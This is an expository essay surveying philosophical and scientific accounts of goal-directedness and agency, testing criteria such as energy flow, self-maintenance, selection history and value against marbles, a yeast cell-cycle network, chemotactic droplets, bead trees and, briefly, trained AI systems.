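Nagel's idea is that goal-directed systems coordinate things that the laws of nature leave independent. When a marble lies two centimetres from the centre of a bowl, the force pulling it back isn't independent of its position, because gravity and the slope at that point fix that force. In a room with a thermostat, the laws of nature allow the heater to be on or off at 15 degrees. The heater comes on in the cold only because someone wired it to the thermostat. If someone cuts the wire, any combination of temperature and heater state can occur.

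It is hard to say which variables must be independent. Even a marble's position is compatible with any speed, so with a careless choice of variables the marble would qualify as goal-directed. Bedau tries six versions of the independence condition and finds a problem with each.

| Version of the condition | Case that causes the problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature meets it |
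| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A steel pendulum above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood fail it, because each responds only to the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring ones | Most goal-directed systems fail it, because they match the correction to the disturbance |
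| The two are independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl meets it, because the balance ends if someone breaks the bowl |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A pendulum meets it if one adds enough contraptions, such as a rubber band whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The fifth version, which Nagel proposed in 1977, is the most promising. His example was the Watt governor, a spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Its arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Bedau replies that slicing the sides off a bowl likewise ends the balance between the marble's displacement and the force that returns it.

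A defender of Nagel could object that these cases differ. The disconnected governor is still there and its arms can take any position, whereas the marble never had a separate part that did the correcting. This distinction would exclude the marble, but it would also imply that foxes and rabbits jointly have a goal, which is doubtful. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, use predators and prey as an example of negative feedback that arises naturally. More foxes means fewer rabbits, which means fewer foxes. If the two populations lived on separate islands, any number of foxes would be compatible with any number of rabbits, so the feedback comes entirely from their interaction.

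Every Boolean network meets the orthogonality condition, including a randomly wired one. In the yeast model, the ten nodes can be on or off in any combination at a given moment, because each node depends only on values one step earlier. The condition therefore can't show that G1 is any more of a goal than a random network's attractor.

### Energy flow

A marble stays at the bottom of a bowl without doing any work, but a human body in a cold room has to burn food to stay at 37 degrees. Principia Cybernetica Web distinguishes stable systems, which return to equilibrium without doing work, from goal-directed systems, which have to act to reach and keep a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Heylighen's definition of a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor is based on this distinction.

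The condition fits the central cases, since every living thing must keep taking in energy or decay. But the energy doesn't have to come from inside the system. Busseniers and colleagues compare a leaf with a sailing boat. The wind moves both, but the boat can zigzag against it.

A leaking bucket under a running tap shows that energy flow is not enough. Let water enter at a rate $Q$ and leave at a rate $k\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the depth, so that a fuller bucket leaks faster. The level stops changing when the two rates are equal:

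$$h = \left(\frac{Q}{k}\right)^2$$

Suppose a tap fills a leaky bucket at a rate of $Q = 2$, and water leaks out at a rate of $k\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the depth and $k = 1$. The water settles at a depth of 4, where the leak matches the inflow. At a depth of 9 it leaks at a rate of 3 and the level falls, and at a depth of 1 it leaks at a rate of 1 and the level rises. If the bucket is tall enough, the level reaches 4 from any starting depth and returns there if someone scoops water out. The level stays at 4 only while the tap runs, so this is an attractor far from equilibrium, but the bucket is no more goal-directed than the marble.

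*The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a paper from CLEA, Heylighen's research centre in Brussels, adds the condition that a goal-directed system must be a *resilient organisation*, a network of reactions that replaces whatever it uses up and survives a wide range of disturbances. This excludes convection cells, the circular flows that form in a liquid heated from below, because a slight drop in the temperature difference can destroy them. Resilience alone would not exclude the bucket, whose level recovers from any amount of added or missing water. The bucket is excluded because neither it nor the water produces itself, so self-production makes the distinction that energy flow was supposed to make.

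Requiring energy flow may also exclude too much. Cool and colleagues object that it rules out their Lenia patterns, because the simulation has no variable for energy. They add that Heylighen's reason for the restriction was mainly intuitive, since a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl doesn't look goal-directed. The Boolean yeast model has no energy variable either. A real yeast cell in G1 needs energy to stay alive, but the network's wiring doesn't include that need.

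Cool and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness by the shape of a system's basin of attraction. Relevant features might include how many ways the attractor can vary, how disturbances move the system along it, and what happens near the basin's edge. Goal-directedness would then be a matter of degree, with the marble in a bowl at the low end of the scale.

A scale of this kind must still rank the right things higher. A marble in a circular groove can rest anywhere along the ring. After a push, it returns to the bottom of the groove but may end up at a different point on the ring. Similarly, a disturbed Lenia pattern regains its form but may head in a new direction. The groove has a more interesting attractor than the bowl, but the marble in it doesn't seem any closer to having a goal. Cool and colleagues leave open whether the shape of the basin is enough.

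### Self-maintenance

An organism makes many of the parts that keep it going, whereas the bucket depends on a tap that it did nothing to create. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich base their account of goals on this difference in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017). They call a structure a *constraint* if it channels a process without being used up by it, as a blood vessel channels blood. A system has *closure* if its constraints depend on one another to keep existing. The heart and the blood vessels, for example, each need the blood supply that the other helps to provide. Mossio and Bich argue that the activity of such a system has a goal, which is to keep the system in existence, because the system exists only as long as that activity maintains it.

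Busseniers and colleagues define self-maintenance mathematically. A set of substances is *closed* if its reactions produce nothing outside the set (Mossio and Bich use the term differently). The set is *self-maintaining* if all its reactions can run without reducing the amount of any substance.

Take two reactions, one that turns two units of $a$ into one of $b$ and one that turns one unit of $b$ into one of $a$. If the first runs $v_1$ times and the second $v_2$ times, the amounts change by

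$$\Delta a = v_2 - 2v_1, \qquad \Delta b = v_1 - v_2$$

For $a$ not to fall, $v_2$ must be at least twice $v_1$, but for $b$ not to fall, $v_2$ can't exceed $v_1$. These conditions can't both hold while the reactions are running, so the set is not self-maintaining. If one unit of $b$ turns into one of $c$ and back again, equal rates keep both amounts constant, and the set is self-maintaining. But two substances that turn into each other can settle at chemical equilibrium, so the formal condition needs an addition to exclude systems like the marble.

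Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) propose a stricter account in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. They call a process *terminal* if it runs until some quantity can change no further, as when sugar spreads evenly through tea. External conditions determine where it ends. In a *target-directed* process, the system itself produces the conditions that determine the end. A marble's descent is terminal. So is the formation of a convection cell, because the temperature difference and the liquid determine the cell's form, and the flow helps to even out that difference.

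Their example of a target-directed system is the *autogen*, a hypothetical relative of a virus. It contains two catalysts, each of which speeds up the formation of the other from raw materials nearby. On their own, the catalysts would use up the materials or drift apart. But their reactions also release molecules that assemble into a shell. The shell grows best where the catalysts are most active, so it tends to enclose them before the raw materials run out. The reactions then stop. If the shell breaks where there are fresh materials, the reactions restart and continue until a new shell closes around the catalysts. Sometimes this produces two autogens.

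Each of the autogen's two processes supplies what the other needs and stops the other from running to its natural end. Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that the closed shell is a target that belongs to the system. They use this to answer Babcock and McShea, whom they describe as tracing all goal-directedness to outside influences. Each process depends on conditions outside itself, but the other process produces those conditions, so they are inside the autogen.

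The closed autogen looks much like a marble at rest, since nothing is happening in it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas could reply that its reactions stopped short of the end they would otherwise have reached. A wall halfway down a bowl would also stop a marble short, but the autogen's own reactions built the shell that stopped them. This is a real difference, but the autogen is still a problem for Heylighen's account, because the closed shell lasts without a continuing flow of energy and so doesn't seem to be a far-from-equilibrium attractor. The two accounts apparently disagree about the autogen, which Deacon and García-Valdecasas consider the minimal case of goal-directedness.

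Self-maintenance also fits some familiar goals badly. A torpedo doesn't maintain itself, so its goal would have to come from the people who built it, which is roughly what Principia Cybernetica Web concludes about artificial systems. Pacific salmon are harder to explain, because they swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. Busseniers and colleagues acknowledge that a system's goals are sometimes unrelated to its survival or work against it.

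Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, connect goals and self-maintenance more loosely. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor in an organism's patterns of sensing and moving. Such goals are related as means and ends to one another and to maintaining the organism's sensorimotor organisation as a whole. A short-lived goal, such as reaching for a branch, can therefore count as a goal even if it does nothing for survival by itself. The salmon remains a problem because it dies after spawning, which ends the organisation its behaviour was supposed to maintain.

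The yeast network depends on the rest of the cell to make its proteins, using food from outside. If goals require self-maintenance, G1 can be a goal only of the cell, as a stage in a cycle that keeps the cell and its descendants going.

### Selection history

*Selected-effect* theories use a mechanism's evolutionary history to explain what it is for. A state is the mechanism's end if the mechanism exists because it brought about that state in earlier generations and so helped its bearers reproduce. For example, a salmon's drive to spawn has spawning as its end, even though spawning kills the salmon, because its ancestors left offspring that way. A marble has no end under these theories because it has no ancestors.

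A system's history also gives us grounds for calling an outcome a failure, which the mathematics of attractors cannot do. If a salmon swims up the wrong river, its behaviour shows only where it went, but its ancestry gives us a reason to call this a mistake. The same applies to the thermostat with the bad sensor, except that its history involves a designer.

Mayr's lucky mutation is a difficulty for this theory. The first animal with a new goal-coding program would behave just like its descendants, but the theory implies that its behaviour would have no purpose until selection had acted. A defender can accept this for functions, since it isn't absurd to say that a new trait has no function yet. It is less plausible for goals, because the animal is already searching and correcting its course. Wright's plankton pose a related difficulty. Selection has acted on them, but it favoured an effect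 of their movement that is different from the light level they follow.

The yeast network is a mixed case. Selection probably favoured ending each division in G1, because a cell that failed to leave mitosis would have few descendants. But the large basin also includes states that a dividing cell never passes through, and the network's return to G1 from those states may be largely a by-product of the order of the steps. On a selected-effect theory, then, reaching G1 could be the network's function during a normal division but not after every disturbance from which it recovers.

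Deacon and García-Valdecasas object more generally that natural selection requires organisms that reproduce, and that reproduction requires metabolic work that already seems directed at an end. They quote Pittendrigh, who wrote that the goal of perpetuation helps to cause natural selection but does not cause itself. CLEA similarly argues that evolutionary theory explains how subordinate goals develop but takes the goal of survival for granted.

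This is a problem only if the first reproducing systems had goals. A defender of selected effects can say that the earliest replicators were chemical systems without goals, and that goals appeared after selection had acted on them. The first replicators would then need a chemical explanation that doesn't mention goals, which most researchers on the origin of life try to give anyway. The objection therefore doesn't refute the theory, but if metabolism is goal-directed from the start, selection can't be the source of goals.

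### Value

Bedau argues that a marble settling in a bowl isn't pursuing a goal because settling brings no benefit, and supports this with two imagined cases in which it does. In the first, an animal has an organ of balance in which a marble-like object rolls in a bowl-like one. The animal keeps its balance when the object is at the bottom, which is good for the animal. In the second, people place a bowl with a marble in it on a surface to test whether the surface is steady. In both cases the marble moves exactly as it would in an ordinary bowl, but it is now part of a goal-directed system.

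The marble also has more complicated surroundings in these cases, but Bedau denies that this makes the difference, because a simple equilibrium system could be part of an elaborate solar system without anything there having a goal. The crucial addition is an animal or a person who benefits.

To benefit in this sense, a thing must have interests that don't depend on what anyone else wants from it. Water is good for a plant, which can flourish or wither even though it presumably has no desires. The vortex in an emptying bath also needs water to continue, but Bedau denies that it has interests, so the water is not good for it. The leaking bucket can't benefit either, because it has no interests.

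The marble in the organ and the marble in an ordinary bowl have the same attractor and the same basin. If, as Bedau argues, only one of them is part of a goal-directed system, then analysing a network's attractors and basins is not enough to identify goals.

Value is meant to be necessary for goal-directed behaviour but not sufficient, since the sun benefits plants without aiming to. However, it may not be necessary. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest rolls it back with its bill, and will do the same with other round objects. Rolling a ball into the nest benefits nobody, though the behaviour looks just as goal-directed. Bedau allows that believing or intending the result to be valuable may be enough, which covers people who pursue harmful goals, but the goose probably has no such belief. One could reply that rolling objects into the nest usually benefits geese, but the condition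 would then apply to a type of behaviour, and deciding what belongs to that type would probably involve the behaviour's history.

Another worry is that values may not be part of nature. Bedau quotes the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who held that observers project value onto the world and that no value would remain if all consciousness disappeared. If so, goals might be projections too. Bedau replies that the account needs only the kind of value involved in health, not justice or moral rightness, and that people can investigate whether a plant is healthy.

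The account also risks being circular if we define a thing's good by its natural ends, as Aristotle did, and its ends by its good. Bedau answers that other theories of the good are available, and that two concepts can help explain each other even if neither is more basic. The first answer is stronger, because if we don't know whether yeast has goals, asking about its interests helps little unless we can identify those interests independently.

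If a plant has interests, a yeast cell presumably does too, and it usually benefits from ending a division in G1. But in the model a cell can also reach G1 without copying its DNA, which would be disastrous. Both routes end in the same attractor, so whether returning to G1 is good for the cell depends partly on how it got there.

### The observer

Perhaps the difference lies in the people describing the systems. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that a system behaves in a goal-directed way exactly when its entropy falls. Entropy here measures uncertainty about the system's state. If state $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

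$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In goal-directed behaviour, many starting states lead to a few final ones, so $H$ falls. In the published ten-node model of fission yeast, for example, $H$ starts at $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits if all 1,024 starting states are equally likely. The table shows the result after every run has reached its attractor.

| Final state | Starting states that lead there | Contribution to $H$ in bits |
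|---|---|---|
| G1 | 762 | 0.32 |
| The three states of the cycle | 120, 84 and 4 | 0.69 |
| Two other fixed points | 18 each | 0.20 |
| Nine other fixed points | 2 each | 0.16 |
| All final states | 1,024 | 1.37 |

The uncertainty about the network's state falls from 10 bits to 1.37, so the network has lost most of the information about where it started. Runs in the cycle still change state at every step, but the uncertainty stays the same. The uncertainty about which attractor the network has reached is 1.15 bits.

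But a marble settling in a bowl loses even more entropy. If we divide the bowl into 1,024 equal patches and the marble is equally likely to start in any of them, the uncertainty about its position falls from 10 bits to zero. The fall in entropy therefore can't distinguish the yeast network from the marble, and if a larger fall meant a stronger goal, the marble would have the stronger goal.

Samengo accepts that any fall in entropy is enough for an observer to define a goal. Whether entropy falls depends on what the observer counts as part of the system. Since the basic laws of physics are reversible, information about the marble's starting point survives in the tiny motions of the bowl and the air. If we included those motions, the entropy would not fall.

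Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. The gas alone seems to have the goal of gathering on the left. But when we include the demon's memory, which records what each molecule was doing, the total entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears.

Samengo argues that observers attribute purposes to a system when the source of its order is not evident or would take too much effort to describe. On this view, nobody gains anything by giving the marble a goal, because we can easily predict its movement from gravity and the shape of the bowl. But we can't follow everything in the brain of a dog burying a bone, and "it wants to hide the bone" is a short description that works.

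Daniel Dennett's related idea, the *intentional stance*, is to predict what something will do by treating it as if it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. According to Okasha, Dennett thought it was a mistake to ask whether an animal's behaviour really comes from beliefs and desires, and that the only question is whether it is useful to study the behaviour this way.

The weakness of this answer is that the usefulness of a description depends on who is making the prediction, so the network would have a goal for some people but not others. "It is heading for G1" helps someone who knows nothing about the wiring. It adds little for a researcher who has the ten update rules and can predict every run, including the 262 that don't end in G1.

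Describing behaviour by a goal can also be convenient but misleading. Okasha discusses *Portia*, a hunting spider that takes long detours to reach its prey, even when it has to lose sight of the prey. Experiments suggest that the spider chooses each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, although it appears to plan its route. Someone satisfied with planning as the explanation would not have discovered this rule.

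Bedau objects to any account on which a system has a goal only if people care about its end state. On such an account, nothing had goals before people existed, and organisms that nobody ever discovers have none. Nor does a marble acquire a goal when someone starts to care where it stops. Dennett's view can avoid the first two problems if what matters is whether the intentional stance would be useful to a possible observer. The objection is harder for Samengo to avoid, having concluded that purposeful agents are a mental construct of observers. Attributing goals is itself a goal-directed activity, so the observer must also be observed. Samengo suggests that this second observation happens within the same brain, but admits that the account of the self is unfinished.

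Okasha's doubts start from the variety of processes people call goal-directed. A tadpole becomes a frog, an injured salamander regrows a limb, and a salmon finds its home stream. Each reliably reaches an end, but explaining one tells us nothing about how the others work. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology rarely use the term "goal-directed", and psychologists have found that people from an early age see purposes where there are none. Okasha therefore suggests that these processes may have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. Goal-directedness would then not be a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists in nature independently of our interests.

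A bias towards seeing purposes would explain why we group these cases together, but it would not show that every attribution of a goal is a projection. Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson that looks for a difference in the animal itself. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, the action is a habit, and if it stops, the action depended on whether the rat still wanted the food. A marble can't be tested this way, because it has no valuation of the bottom of the bowl that could be changed while leaving the way down unchanged. The yeast model has no separate valuation of G1 either.

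It may therefore be better to distinguish several kinds of goal-directedness than to look for one. Beni and Friston (2024) propose distinguishing them by the "temporal thickness" of a system's model of the world, roughly how far the model extends in time. A planning animal would then rank well above a bacterium. But Virgo and colleagues showed that an observer can attribute a trivial model even to a doorstop, so the ranking would have to count only models that the system actually uses.

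As with Keijzer's migrating knot, behaviour doesn't settle how precisely to describe a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that studying the mechanism runs into the same problem, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In the yeast model, the goal might be G1, which 762 starting states reach, or any fixed point in which the protein complex that drives division is off. All twelve fixed points fit the second description, and a total of 816 starting states lead to them. Nothing in the model favours either description. A biologist might prefer G1 because of what it does for the cell, but that reason depends on value or selection.

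### The six answers compared

An ordinary marble fails all four criteria for pursuing a goal: energy flow, self-maintenance, selection history and value. Each criterion depends on facts that a list of a system's states and transitions leaves out, such as what the system is made of, where it came from or whom it benefits. The table applies each criterion to the marble, the yeast network and a woodpecker hunting for grubs.

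| What a goal requires | Marble in a bowl | Yeast network returning to G1 | Woodpecker hunting for grubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent variables | Depends on which variables count | Yes, but so does any Boolean network | Yes |
| Energy flow | No | Yes in a living cell; the model leaves energy out | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | No | Only as part of the cell | Yes |
| Selection history | No | Probably after a normal division; doubtful after other disturbances | Yes |
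| Value | No, unless someone or something uses it | Usually, for the cell | Yes |
| An observer who gains by attributing a goal | No, because gravity predicts its path as easily | Depends on how well the observer knows the wiring | Yes |

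## Which non-living systems would count as agents?

A torpedo that steers towards a ship has a goal on several of these accounts, but most people would hesitate to call it an agent, because a naval officer chose the ship. An agent acts, and at least some of its goals are its own. Babcock and McShea (2024) argue in *Agency as internal control* that every agent is goal-directed, but a goal-directed thing is an agent only if it has the right kind of internal hierarchy, which gives it some control.

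Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, draw no such line. They use "goal" for any preferred state that a system moves towards, including a simple set point, and describe even gene networks as flexible problem-solvers. They rank systems by a "cognitive light cone", roughly the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar around it, while a person may work to stabilise food prices for the next century. They therefore ask how large a system's goals are instead of whether it is an agent. But this approach relies heavily on the word "preferred". The yeast network usually ends in G1, and it is unclear what saying that it prefers G1 would add.

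### Three conditions

Russell and Norvig's well-known textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. A thermostat qualifies, and a mousetrap arguably does too. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that "sensing" and "acting" need explaining as much as "agent" does, and they propose three conditions instead.

The first condition is *individuality*, which means the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone uses them together. If every agent's border depended on an observer, the observer would need a second observer, and so on. Marshall and colleagues looked for borders in the pattern of causal influence, while Barandiaran and colleagues look at which processes keep one another going.

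*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system must be a source of activity and not just undergo what happens to it. Supplying the energy is not the test, since a gliding bird acts although the wind carries it. Nor is it enough to measure which side has more influence, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way. What matters is that the agent sometimes changes the terms of the interaction:

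$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

$S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent changes $p$, the part of $Q$ it can affect, during some interval $T$. For example, the diver's muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then causes the fall.

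Finally, *normativity* requires the system to act according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
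| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then describe a kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. Its processes form a network in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The system also changes its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. The norm comes from this dependence, because some changes would end the network and others would preserve it.

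The definition doesn't mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes to be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, so non-living systems may be agents too.

Their bacterium is a more special case than it seems, because one of their footnotes, read strictly, would exclude some ordinary bacterial behaviour. In it, they rule out regulation by a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole. The simple model of chemotaxis describes such a subsystem, since its set point $V/k$ is the same whether the cell is starving or well fed. *E. coli* also swims towards some substances that it can't use as food. This may be why the table specifies swimming that depends on metabolism.

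### Must an agent anticipate?

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose a framework for a general theory of agency that separates four properties.

| Property | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints that keep it going, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame or a convection cell |
| Goal-directedness | Favours changes that keep it viable | A machine with a goal set from outside |
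| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures | Fixed feedback on variables that someone else chose |
| Open-endedness | Rebuilds the range of things it can sense, do and aim at | Adjustment within a fixed range |

They don't treat these as successive levels. A machine can pursue a goal its designer gave it without being autonomous, and a chemical system can carry traces of its past without maintaining itself.

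López-Díaz and Gershenson classify the 2009 definition among those that equate agency with robust goal-directedness, and object that such accounts don't distinguish a cell from a thermostat. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues. A thermostat's metal strip will last for decades in a drawer, so its parts don't depend on one another to persist, and the thermostat fails the first condition of their definition. The real disagreement is about anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson require the system to produce an internal structure that guides present action by what may happen later, whereas the earlier definition requires only that the action help to maintain the system.

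To make this testable, they propose several measures. The *semantic closure index* concerns a system's "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal to its effect:

$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W(i)\,\chi_{\text{internal}}(i)\,\chi_{\text{functional}}(i)}{\sum_i W(i)}$$

$W(i)$ is the importance of part $i$ to the system's survival. The first $\chi$ is 1 if the system itself makes or maintains the part, and the second is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the response. Otherwise each is 0. A thermostat scores 0 because a factory made all of its interpreters. Suppose a bacterium has four equally important interpreters: its receptors, CheR, CheB and its motors. It scores 1 because it makes them all.

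The bacteria that Alon and colleagues engineered are harder to score because they made their own CheR, but the experimenters controlled how much. The index is 1 if we count CheR as internal and 3/4 if we don't. López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest reporting a separate graded score for each constraint, which would handle such cases better.

Their *anticipatory modulation index* measures how much knowing a system's internal variables improves predictions of its actions that are already based on its surroundings and past. It has a similar weakness. In the simple model of chemotaxis, a cell's starting methylation level and the history of food determine its present methylation level. A researcher who knew both would predict the cell's actions no better by measuring methylation, so the index would be zero, even though the cell relies on methylation at every moment. A researcher with a shorter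 record of the food could get a positive index for the same cell.

López-Díaz and Gershenson put more weight on intervention. If disrupting the internal variable specifically impairs useful action in new conditions, the system was probably using it. But this would not show that the variable is about the future. A bacterium's methylation, for example, records the recent past, which is useful because food that has been increasing along the bacterium's path often continues to increase.

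### What inherited goals leave open

On both of these accounts, an agent can be doing exactly what evolution shaped it to do. Desmond, in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, thinks they miss what is distinctive about agency, because if natural selection has fixed how an organism responds to each stimulus, the organism is no more the cause of its behaviour than a robot lawnmower is.

Desmond represents such behaviour as a function, $B = f(\Gamma)$, where $\Gamma$ is everything the organism senses and $B$ is what it does. Selection has in effect fixed these responses in advance. Agency begins when they fail because the organism's inherited goals conflict or its situation is new, and the individual has to settle on one course of action. Desmond compares this to *symmetry breaking* in physics, in which a system with several equivalent possible states ends up in one of them.

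But a pencil balanced on its point also breaks a symmetry when it falls. Desmond answers that an agent breaks the symmetry itself, by weighing several goals. That excludes the pencil, but we then need to know what distinguishes weighing goals from an accident, which is close to the question we started with.

Desmond also appeals to a result about *partially observable Markov decision processes*, which model choices made with incomplete information. Some problems about them are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Desmond infers that no set of commands could fully determine an organism's behaviour in such conditions. This doesn't follow, because the result concerns finding the best policy, and an organism can follow a simple rule that is good enough, as a robot lawnmower does on a bumpy lawn.

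Under the model, a droplet or a flame is not a candidate for agency, because it has no inherited goals that could leave its next action undecided. A machine might be a candidate, because its designers' instructions can leave its next action undecided.

### Droplets, flames and metal beads

Some simple physical systems behave as if they were looking for something. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) put an oil droplet containing a fatty acid into a maze filled with alkaline liquid, with an acid-soaked gel at the exit. The droplet travelled through the maze to the gel. The difference in acidity between its two sides made its surface tension uneven, and the resulting flows drove it towards the acid.

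Unlike William James's iron filings, which stay pressed against the card, the droplet gets round the walls. It can do this because the acid has already spread along the corridors, so following the acidity at each point leads to the exit. The droplet never has to move away from the acid to reach it later. It can also go on existing without the acid, so reaching the gel is not a norm of its own.

In a candle flame, heat from the burning vaporises wax, and the vapour feeds the burning. Each process would stop without the other, so the flame seems to meet the first part of the 2009 definition. It also draws in fresh air as the hot gas rises. Whether it counts as an agent then depends on whether it changes its exchange with the air or merely has one. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of this distinction is incomplete. López-Díaz and Gershenson exclude the flame because it doesn't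 produce or repair the constraints that sustain it. It uses up its wax and wick and can't replace them.

Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) built a more impressive system, which they describe in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*. They placed conducting beads in a viscous liquid and applied a voltage. The beads joined into a branching tree that carried current and moved like a worm. Three things drove the motion: the applied electric field, the forces between the electrically polarised beads, and the flow of the liquid. Over time the tree changed towards arrangements with a lower electrical resistance. At a fixed voltage $V$, a structure with resistance $R$ dissipates energy at the rate

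$$P = \frac{V^2}{R}$$

so halving the resistance doubles the energy flowing through it. The tree moved to positions where it received more energy and avoided conditions that reduced the supply. When the experimenters damaged it, it reassembled.

This tree is closer to being an agent than the droplet is, because the energy it moves towards also maintains it. A thermostat, by contrast, is not maintained by the warmth of the room. The tree could therefore be said to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own organisation and that nobody stored in the beads.

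One could test this reading by arranging the dish so that the strongest current would tear the tree apart. If the tree went there anyway, it would be following the current, not preserving itself. That would not clearly make it less of an agent than *E. coli*, which also follows chemicals that do it no good. The larger difference is that a bacterium makes its own receptors and motors, while the tree makes neither its beads nor anything else it needs. The tree is a borderline case under the 2009 definition and fails the 2026 one.

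### Reaction networks and simulated creatures

The best non-living candidates may be chemical. Barandiaran and colleagues point to minimal protocells, which are networks of reactions that produce their own components and a membrane around them. A protocell that pumps ions across its membrane to keep its internal concentrations within safe limits would satisfy all three conditions. Whether it is alive is debatable, but it would be much simpler than any known organism. A self-maintaining set of reactions in a beaker does not qualify, because it does not enclose itself or regulate what gets in.

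Deacon and García-Valdecasas's autogen may be an agent by the 2009 definition, since closing its shell arguably counts as regulating an exchange in order to survive. López-Díaz and Gershenson, however, treat this kind of organisation as at most a candidate for minimal autonomy, because it has no separate way of sensing and responding.

Each part of a Lenia pattern depends on the parts around it, and three of the four patterns tended to turn away from hidden regions that could destroy them. If simulated processes count as processes, those three come close to meeting the 2009 definition. They fail both the later definition and Heylighen's definition of a goal because the simulation includes no exchange of matter or energy.

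Albantakis's animats do worse, even the one with an integrated brain. Missing a block doesn't harm an animat in its own lifetime, because it neither damages the animat nor shortens its run.

### Trained AI systems

Most trained AI systems fail the three conditions much as the thermostat does, because people build them, keep them running and choose their training targets. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) conclude that any agency a machine seems to have reflects that of its makers.

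An AI system might still have goals. One behavioural method measures how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it optimises for a given goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* applies this method to a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. Measuring the mouse's abilities separately may help with such cases. But the difficulty with Keijzer's knot remains, since the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

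Another method is to train a classifier to detect goal-directedness in a model's internal activity, but the researchers must first decide which examples count as goal-directed. The paper concludes that such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system.

López-Díaz and Gershenson's interventions would go further than passive probing, though researchers would still have to choose the variables. The argument still allows researchers to compare proposed goals. If one goal predicts an AI system's behaviour in new situations much better than another, that is evidence about the system, even if a third description predicts it as well as the better one.

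### Is biological agency an empty concept?

All of this assumes that "agent" is a useful word for things without minds, which DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) dispute in *Biological agency*. They argue against the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of mentally represented goals, which only some animals are capable of. They think these leave nothing for a general notion of agency to explain. Reaching a stable end state doesn't show that a system has a goal, because animals reliably reach death from many starting points and nobody thinks that death is their goal. If a stem cell dies without becoming a specialised cell, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it failed or did what it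 was aiming at.

Their main complaint is that experiments can't test claims about agency. Biologists can remove a signalling molecule and see whether a wound still heals, but they can't remove the organism's agency and leave everything else in place. Saying that the organism pursues the goal of healing also doesn't predict when healing will fail. And because no one can disturb an organism "as a whole" without disturbing its parts, no experiment could show that the whole, rather than some part, caused an effect.

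Some biologists say *E. coli* makes a decision when it switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne describe the bacterium as a system with more than one attractor, and compare it with convection cells, which can also switch between patterns of flow. If switching is enough for choice, heated liquids make choices too. The three conditions would exclude convection cells, which don't regulate their surroundings to preserve themselves. But DiFrisco and Gawne object to accounts of agency based on metabolic self-maintenance, arguing that biologists can explain everything those accounts describe without the word "agency".

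DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness. The warning about the word is fair, but Barandiaran and colleagues' definition doesn't mention awareness.

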